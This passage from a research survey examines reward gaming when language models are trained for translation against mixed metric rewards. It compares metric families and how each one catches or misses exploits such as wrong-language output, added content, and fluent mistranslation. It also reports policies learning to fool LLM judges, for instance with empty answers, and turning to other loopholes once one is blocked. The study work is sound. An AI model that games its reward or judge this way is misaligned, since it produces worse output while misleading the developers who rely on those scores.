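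That protection disappears if another metric in the mixture chose the references, as MetricX did for TranslateGemma's chrF reward.

### Which exploits get past which metrics?

The table covers five ways of gaming a translation reward. "Evidence" means an experiment showed a metric of that family catching or missing the exploit. "Inference" means the answer follows only from how the metric works.

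| Exploit | Lexical, with a human reference | Neural reference-based | Quality estimation | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | Catches it (evidence) | COMET misses it, BLEURT catches it (evidence) | Misses it (evidence) | Catches it if the prompt names the language (inference) |
| Added content | Catches it, as the extra words match nothing (inference) | May miss it (inference) | Misses it (evidence) | Catches some of it (evidence) |
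| Fluent mistranslation | Catches it if the reference is good (inference) | MetricX and XCOMET miss some that COMET-22 catches (evidence) | Misses some (evidence) | Misses some (inference from mathematics) |
| Wrong names | Notices them, but the score falls little in a long text (evidence for the first part) | COMET often misses them (evidence) | Often misses them (inference) | Depends on what the model knows (inference) |
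| Copying or paraphrasing the source | Catches it, except for shared names and numbers (inference) | May miss it (inference) | Misses paraphrases (evidence) | Catches it if the prompt names the language (inference) |

No experiment has tested each family of metrics separately and shown that they all miss the same exploit. The closest evidence is from TranslateGemma. Wrong names became more frequent in its Japanese-to-English translations even though its reward combined different kinds of metrics, but its team did not test the parts of the reward separately.

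Quality estimation is the weakest column, so adding a second quality estimator gives little protection. The lexical column looks strongest, although most of its entries are inferred and all of them depend on good references. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022), which tested metrics on 68 kinds of translation error, recommends combining metrics with different strengths, but also giving more weight to the source and less to overlap with the reference. The second recommendation makes sense for judging ordinary translations, but in a reward it would shift weight towards quality estimation and make the mixture more likely to miss the same errors.

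### Does enough optimization always find the shared error?

There is a simple argument that mixing metrics can only postpone reward gaming. Any finite set of imperfect metrics will jointly overrate some outputs. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whatever the reason for the score. With enough training, the model should therefore produce the outputs that all the metrics overrate.

The size of a shared error matters more than whether one exists. If the combined reward never differs from true quality by more than e, the highest-scoring output is at most 2e worse than the best possible one. So a mixture that leaves only small shared errors would be good enough. The hotel review shows how large a single metric's error can be, but nobody has measured the largest error of a mixture.

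A policy also can't learn to repeat an output that it never samples. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied 14 kinds of empty answer that fool some judges, such as a lone opening brace. They define a pattern's exposure as

responses per training step × how often the policy writes the pattern × how often the judge accepts it.

One judge accepted the brace on 63 percent of problems. Yet a policy trained on that judge for 300 steps produced only 5 empty answers of any kind in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit them. Lyu and colleagues then planted the patterns in other policies' fine-tuning data. Twelve of the 21 runs on hard problems led to exploitation, and in all 12 the policy learned the pattern with the highest exposure first.

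On this account, a mixture helps by reducing how often an exploit earns a reward. The time until exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so halving the acceptance rate would about double that time but would not prevent exploitation. The result may understate the risk for metrics with continuous scores, which can reward a policy for each small step towards an exploit it would never have sampled outright. Rentschler and Roberts did not plant an exploit in their policy, and it still found reasoning that worked on four judges.

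The best-supported reply to the argument is to add a check on something verifiable. In Liu and colleagues' WALAR experiments, a language check cut wrong-language outputs from 92.4 to 4.0 percent. But such a check doesn't prevent other kinds of gaming. When Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one pattern in four runs, the policies exploited other patterns instead.

Checks on correctness are more general. Rentschler and Roberts gave the judge the true answer for 10 percent of the training problems, and accuracy stayed stable. With only 1 percent, accuracy declined slightly, though the training may have been too short for the problems without true answers to cause a larger drop.

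Zhou made the judge commit to its own answer before using the policy's answer, which reduced its acceptance of wrong answers from 71.9 to 1.2 percent. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Neither method is easy to apply to translation, because two correct translations may share few words and comparing them requires another metric.

Limiting how far the policy moves also works, but the guarantee is weak. Suppose the original policy writes an exploit with probability ε, and the new policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from it is at most D, measured in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). The new policy can then write the exploit with a probability of at most

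(D + ln 2) / ln(1/ε).

A limit of 1 nat allows a one-in-a-million exploit in up to 12 percent of outputs, and a limit of 5 nats allows it in up to 41 percent. In two of Wang's settings, policies trained without a penalty had moved between 5 and 16 nats by the time they were clearly fooling the judge. A penalty strict enough to rule out rare exploits would probably rule out much real improvement too. Early stopping avoided the collapse with a single self-judging policy, but Rentschler and Roberts needed correct answers to know when to stop.

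Developers can also retrain the metrics. Wolf and colleagues found that new labels on the policy's latest outputs reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Amrhein and Sennrich trained COMET on additional synthetic examples but could not fully remove its insensitivity to names and numbers. Larger judges also help. Wang found that with the smaller policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 99 percent of wrong answers by the end of training, while a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 47 percent, up from 16 percent before training.

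## How can one tell whether a mixed reward has been gamed?

A developer who trains on one metric can check the result with metrics from other families, but each family used in the reward leaves one fewer for the check. TranslateGemma's reward included quality estimation, a lexical metric and LLM judges, which left COMET-22, a neural reference-based metric. The 12-billion-parameter TranslateGemma scored higher on COMET-22 than a larger Gemma model, even though professional translators found fewer errors in the larger model's translations.

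### Interference reaches metrics outside the reward

In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues measured metric interference when a metric is used to pick training data and when it is used to pick among finished translations. They did not study reinforcement learning.

In the first experiment, the researchers used three reference-free metrics, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX, to each select 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. They trained a small Gemma model on each selection and another on random pairs. For English to Chinese, each model scored best on the metric used to select its data and on that metric's reference-based counterpart. Most metrics still scored the models trained on selected data above the one trained on random data. The worst exception was English to German with data selected using XCOMET. Compared with random data, this selection raised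 the reference-based XCOMET score from 62.3 to 64.9 but lowered chrF from 50.8 to 39.6 and COMET-22 from 69.3 to 65.5.

The second experiment used MBR decoding with 20 candidates from Unbabel's translation model Tower-v2. From English to Chinese, selecting by COMET-22 raised COMET-22 from 87.2 to 88.4 and CometKiwi from 81.2 to 82.0, but lowered chrF from 43.2 to 39.8. The rise in CometKiwi could be a real improvement. Pombal and colleagues also compared the 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion version that used no metric, to see what a real improvement looks like. For the larger model, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on more than 70 percent of segments. With selection by COMET, they did so on about 63 percent. Even where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost 2 points, a difference that would normally mean people prefer the new system 95 percent of the time.

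Selecting by BLEURT, without using COMET, inflated COMET scores in the same way but by less. Human ratings from WMT24 also showed inflated COMET scores for a system that selected by COMET, so chrF's low scores for paraphrases do not fully explain the effect. The paper plots this shift but does not calculate how much agreement with humans fell.

The WMT25 figures come closest to such a number. When Lavie and colleagues left out systems that developers might have tuned on metrics, COMET-22's agreement with humans rose by 0.06, and MetricX-25-QE's rose just as much, from 0.681 to 0.747. MetricX-25 was itself an entry in that year's evaluation task, so other teams could hardly have tuned on it.

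Pombal and colleagues use correlation to explain the effect on related metrics. BLEURT and COMET scores have a correlation of 0.75 across translations of the same source. But selecting by COMET lowered chrF and raised CometKiwi, even though COMET's correlation with chrF (0.67) is higher than its correlation with CometKiwi (0.56). A low correlation with the metric used for selection therefore doesn't make another metric safe for evaluation if the two share errors, as COMET and CometKiwi may.

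### Correcting an inflated score

The same paper proposes a correction, MINTADJUST, which estimates what the interfering metric would have said without interference. When the interfering metric is COMET, it works as follows:

1. Collect translations from a system that did not use COMET, such as Tower-v2 with greedy decoding.
2. Score them with COMET and with chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX.
3. Train a random forest, which averages many small decision trees, to predict the COMET score from the other four.
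4. Score the suspect system's translations with those four metrics, and use the predicted COMET score in place of the real one.

For example, COMET may normally give 0.84 to translations with a certain combination of scores on the four metrics. If it gives 0.88 to a suspect translation with the same combination, MINTADJUST lowers that score to about 0.84. The method needs no human ratings.

Pombal and colleagues tested it on WMT24, where a version of Tower-v2 that selected translations using COMET came first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in human evaluation. The table shows agreement with humans when comparing this system with others (1 is full agreement). The strong opponents are GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

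| Evaluation by | All opponents | Strong opponents |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| CometKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| COMET, corrected by MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |

The MINTADJUST correction made almost no difference on average. Switching to another neural metric, the usual advice, would have been slightly worse than staying with COMET. Pombal and colleagues emphasize that MINTADJUST did better in most language pairs. Agreement rose from 0.548 to 0.602 for English to Japanese, for example, but fell from 0.814 to 0.715 for English to Ukrainian.

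The results for single language pairs suggest that a second neural metric adds little. Against the strong opponents, CometKiwi and XCOMET had exactly the same agreement with human judgments in all 11 pairs, presumably because both ranked the Tower system first every time. chrF often produced the opposite ranking. Human judgments agreed more with the neural metrics from English to Czech (0.996, against 0.019 for chrF), but more with chrF from Japanese to Chinese (0.788, against 0.212 for the neural metrics).

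The choice of input metrics matters more than the correction. Agreement was 0.820 with only QE metrics as inputs and 0.851 with only reference-based metrics. It reached 0.866 when the forest also learned from all the other systems' translations. These variants share one test set, so the best figure is probably slightly too high.

MINTADJUST is harder to apply to a mixed reward because it assumes one interfering metric and several that are mostly clean. If the reward contains all four metric families, every input may be inflated. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that their inputs were already somewhat distorted and hope that using many metrics dilutes the distortion. That can only help with errors the metrics don't share, and Afrin and Shihab proved that shared errors can't be detected from the scores alone.

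### Four practical checks

| Check | Cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out metric from a distant family | Almost none to run, but a lexical metric needs human references | Serious errors that change few words; it also penalizes good paraphrases |
| Held-out LLM judge | At least one model call per output | Errors it shares with other judges or with the policy |
| Counts of wrong languages, unusual lengths and repetition | Almost none | Any failure that nobody thought to count |
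| Human ratings | Professional translators' time | Rare failures, when the sample is small |

A held-out metric should at least match human judgments of ordinary translations. At WMT25, LLM judges matched human judgments best on whole systems but did worse than chrF on individual segments. The best metric overall was TASER-Ref, which has OpenAI's o3 reason about each translation using a reference. It scored 0.846 on systems and 0.549 on segments, compared with 0.558 for YiSi-1, the best metric on segments.

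Judges have since taken the lead on segments too. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reproduces results from the 2026 task, which measured segment-level agreement by correlating differences in score. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.735 on segments and 0.920 on systems, compared with 0.601 and 0.890 for chrF, 0.610 and 0.862 for COMET-22, and 0.426 and 0.724 for CometKiwi-22. By these figures, a strong judge is the best automatic check and chrF is the best cheap one. The small open judges that Guttmann and colleagues tested also make judging cheaper.

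These figures may not hold for a judge related to the system it grades. The main comparison in *Hy-MT3* averages the scores of two judges, one of which is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. That model, with its reasoning mode on, ranked first among the systems, about two points ahead of the next. It ranked fourth under a different judging method that used GPT-OSS-120B. Self-preference is one possible explanation, though the two methods also differ in their instructions.

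Checks from different families can also fail together. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) compared readers' preferences between human and machine translations with scores from MetricX-QE, CometKiwi and a judge based on Gemini 3.1 Pro. All the correlations were negative, from −0.08 to −0.32, because when readers agreed, they usually preferred the human translation, while the automatic scores were higher for the machine translation. A policy that drifted towards the style of the machine translations could therefore pass both the metrics and the judge.

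Metrics are also least informative when all the translations are good. *In the Blind* (2026) found that, among the translations people rated best for each WMT25 paragraph, metric scores correlated with human scores at 0.50 for MetricX, 0.17 for XCOMET and 0.07 for CometKiwi. Across all the rated translations, each metric scored the better of two higher only 56 to 58 percent of the time. A large test set averages out random errors of this kind but not a bias towards the trained policy.

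Simple counts can catch errors that better metrics miss. Some WMT25 systems wrote Serbian in Latin letters instead of the required Cyrillic. They still passed the automatic filter that chose entries for human evaluation, although the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* combined trained metrics with LLM judges. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric could identify catastrophic translations, which people had scored below 10 out of 100. For Serbian, a second human rater reached an F1 of 86 percent, GPT-4.1 74, CometKiwi 55 and chrF 17. The chrF result is odd, since Latin letters don't match a Cyrillic reference, but a few lines of code that count the letters in each script would detect the error.

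Human ratings are noisy too. The Hunyuan Team had ten annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. Their scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of almost 16 points. The team's LLM judge varied by only 3 points between runs, but that doesn't show it is accurate, because a biased judge would have the same bias in every run.

### Reranking as a worked case

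Tan and colleagues combined several of these checks in their reranking study. They selected outputs with CometKiwi-22 and left it out of the evaluation, which used BLEU, chrF++, COMET-22, XCOMET, MetricX and ReMedy, all with human references, plus human ratings for English to Japanese. COMET-22 and XCOMET are weak checks because they are related to CometKiwi-22, but MetricX and ReMedy come from other groups.

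The neural and lexical metrics disagreed for both Japanese and Icelandic. Human ratings supported the neural metrics for Japanese. The study had no human ratings for Icelandic, where they would have been most useful, but the outputs were full of Chinese, so the lexical metrics were right. Disagreement between the two kinds of metrics is a good reason to read the outputs, but it doesn't show which kind is correct.

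Tan and colleagues also retrained the *MT-R1-Zero* models of Feng and colleagues and compared them with reranking. These are the results for English to Chinese, with higher scores better on every metric:

| Model | BLEU | ReMedy | MetricX | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, one sample | 35.2 | 64.6 | −3.10 | 73.6 |
| 7B, best of 1,024 by CometKiwi | 35.4 | 67.0 | −2.31 | 79.1 |
| 7B, trained on CometKiwi | 27.8 | 66.4 | −2.43 | 78.0 |
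| 3B, trained on CometKiwi | 22.9 | 60.6 | −3.97 | 69.8 |
| 3B, trained on BLEU and CometKiwi | 34.3 | 62.0 | −3.50 | 72.0 |

Selection and training brought the 7-billion-parameter model to similar neural scores, but only the trained model has a much lower BLEU score. Higher neural scores therefore don't fully explain the fall in BLEU that Feng and colleagues saw, which makes reward gaming a more likely explanation. The comparison is imperfect because Feng and colleagues started from the base version of Qwen2.5, while Tan and colleagues reranked the output of the instruction-tuned version.

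In the comparison of the two smaller models, adding BLEU to the CometKiwi reward improved all three neural scores, including two from metrics outside the CometKiwi line. In the original experiment with the larger model, XCOMET scores had been higher with CometKiwi alone. The new result is better evidence for the mixture, but it covers only one model size and one language direction and includes no human ratings.

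### Stretching a small human sample

A developer who can afford a few hundred human ratings can combine them with thousands of metric scores. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapt a statistical method called prediction-powered inference to comparisons between two translation systems. People rate both systems on a random sample of segments, and the metric scores both systems on these and on many more. Then

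estimated difference = H + λ × (M_unrated − M_rated),

where H is the average difference in human ratings, M_rated and M_unrated are the average differences in metric score on the rated and unrated segments, and λ is a weight.

Suppose people rate the new system 1.0 point higher, and the metric scores it 4.0 points higher on the rated segments but 3.5 higher on the rest. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 1.0 + 0.5 × (3.5 − 4.0) = 0.75. The estimate drops by 0.25 because, by the metric, the rated segments happened to suit the new system better than the rest did.

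If a policy has learned to collect three undeserved points on every segment, those points don't raise the estimate, because they appear in both metric averages and cancel. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased no matter how biased the metric is. A metric used in the reward can therefore still help with the evaluation, which resolves part of the dilemma.

A gamed metric is less useful for saving human ratings. With the best λ and many unrated segments, the share of ratings saved is about the square of the correlation between human and metric differences. A correlation of 0.5 saves about 25 percent of the ratings, while 0.2 saves only 4 percent. The 2026 segment-level figures, which come from a similar but not identical calculation, would suggest savings of roughly half for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than a fifth for CometKiwi-22. Gaming would probably lower both savings.

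Gao and colleagues tested the method on six WMT datasets, treating the full set of human scores as the truth. The 95 percent confidence intervals from an LLM judge alone contained the true difference only about 30 percent of the time. Adding human ratings for 20 to 200 segments brought this close to 95 percent, with narrower intervals than human ratings alone gave. When there are few ratings, the standard test can produce too many false positives, so Gao and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead.

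The guarantee depends on a random sample. A developer who sends raters only the segments on which metrics disagree will find more failures but can't use those ratings in the formula. However, a random sample of 100 segments has a 37 percent chance of missing a failure that affects 1 percent of outputs, so it makes sense to collect both samples and keep their ratings separate.

### What a fair test would look like

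Nobody has yet compared mixed and same-family rewards under equal conditions with human ratings as the outcome. Such a test could train one policy on four rewards:

- the best single scorer,
- four versions of one QE metric,
- four versions of one neural reference-based metric, and
- one scorer from each family.

The versions should differ in pretraining as well as random seed, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles are more robust when the pretraining also differs. The third reward is included because a mixture with chrF has access to references. If the mixture beat only the QE ensemble, that access could be the reason.

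All four families can supply scorers of similar accuracy. On WMT25 segments, chrF, COMET-22, the judge GEMBA-v2 and MetricX-25-QE all scored between 0.52 and 0.56. The test would still have to measure accuracy again on the policy's own outputs, among translations of the same source. All the ensembles should use the same combination rule. All four rewards should also use the same language and length checks, because in the WALAR experiments a language check had a larger effect than a second metric.

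The runs should stop at the same distances from the original policy, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, rather than after the same number of training steps. A noisy reward may move a policy more slowly than a clear one, so equal steps would not mean equal optimization. At least one distance should be large enough for the single scorer to fail, or the test would provide little evidence about gaming. Each reward also needs several training runs, because whether a policy finds an exploit depends partly on chance.

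Professional translators would then mark errors without knowing which reward produced which translation, and the same person would mark every version of a segment. The sample has to be fairly large. Kovacs and colleagues found an average difference of about 0.25 error points between mixed selection and greedy decoding. If the difference between two versions of a segment has a standard deviation of 3 points, an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference of 0.25 requires around 1,130 segments. A metric with a correlation of 0.5 would cut that to about 850.

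A cheaper preliminary version could train four policies, each on three of the four metric families, leaving out a different family each time and using it to check the result. If checks with one family keep revealing problems that the other three missed, the reward should include that family, and human raters should first evaluate the policy trained without it.
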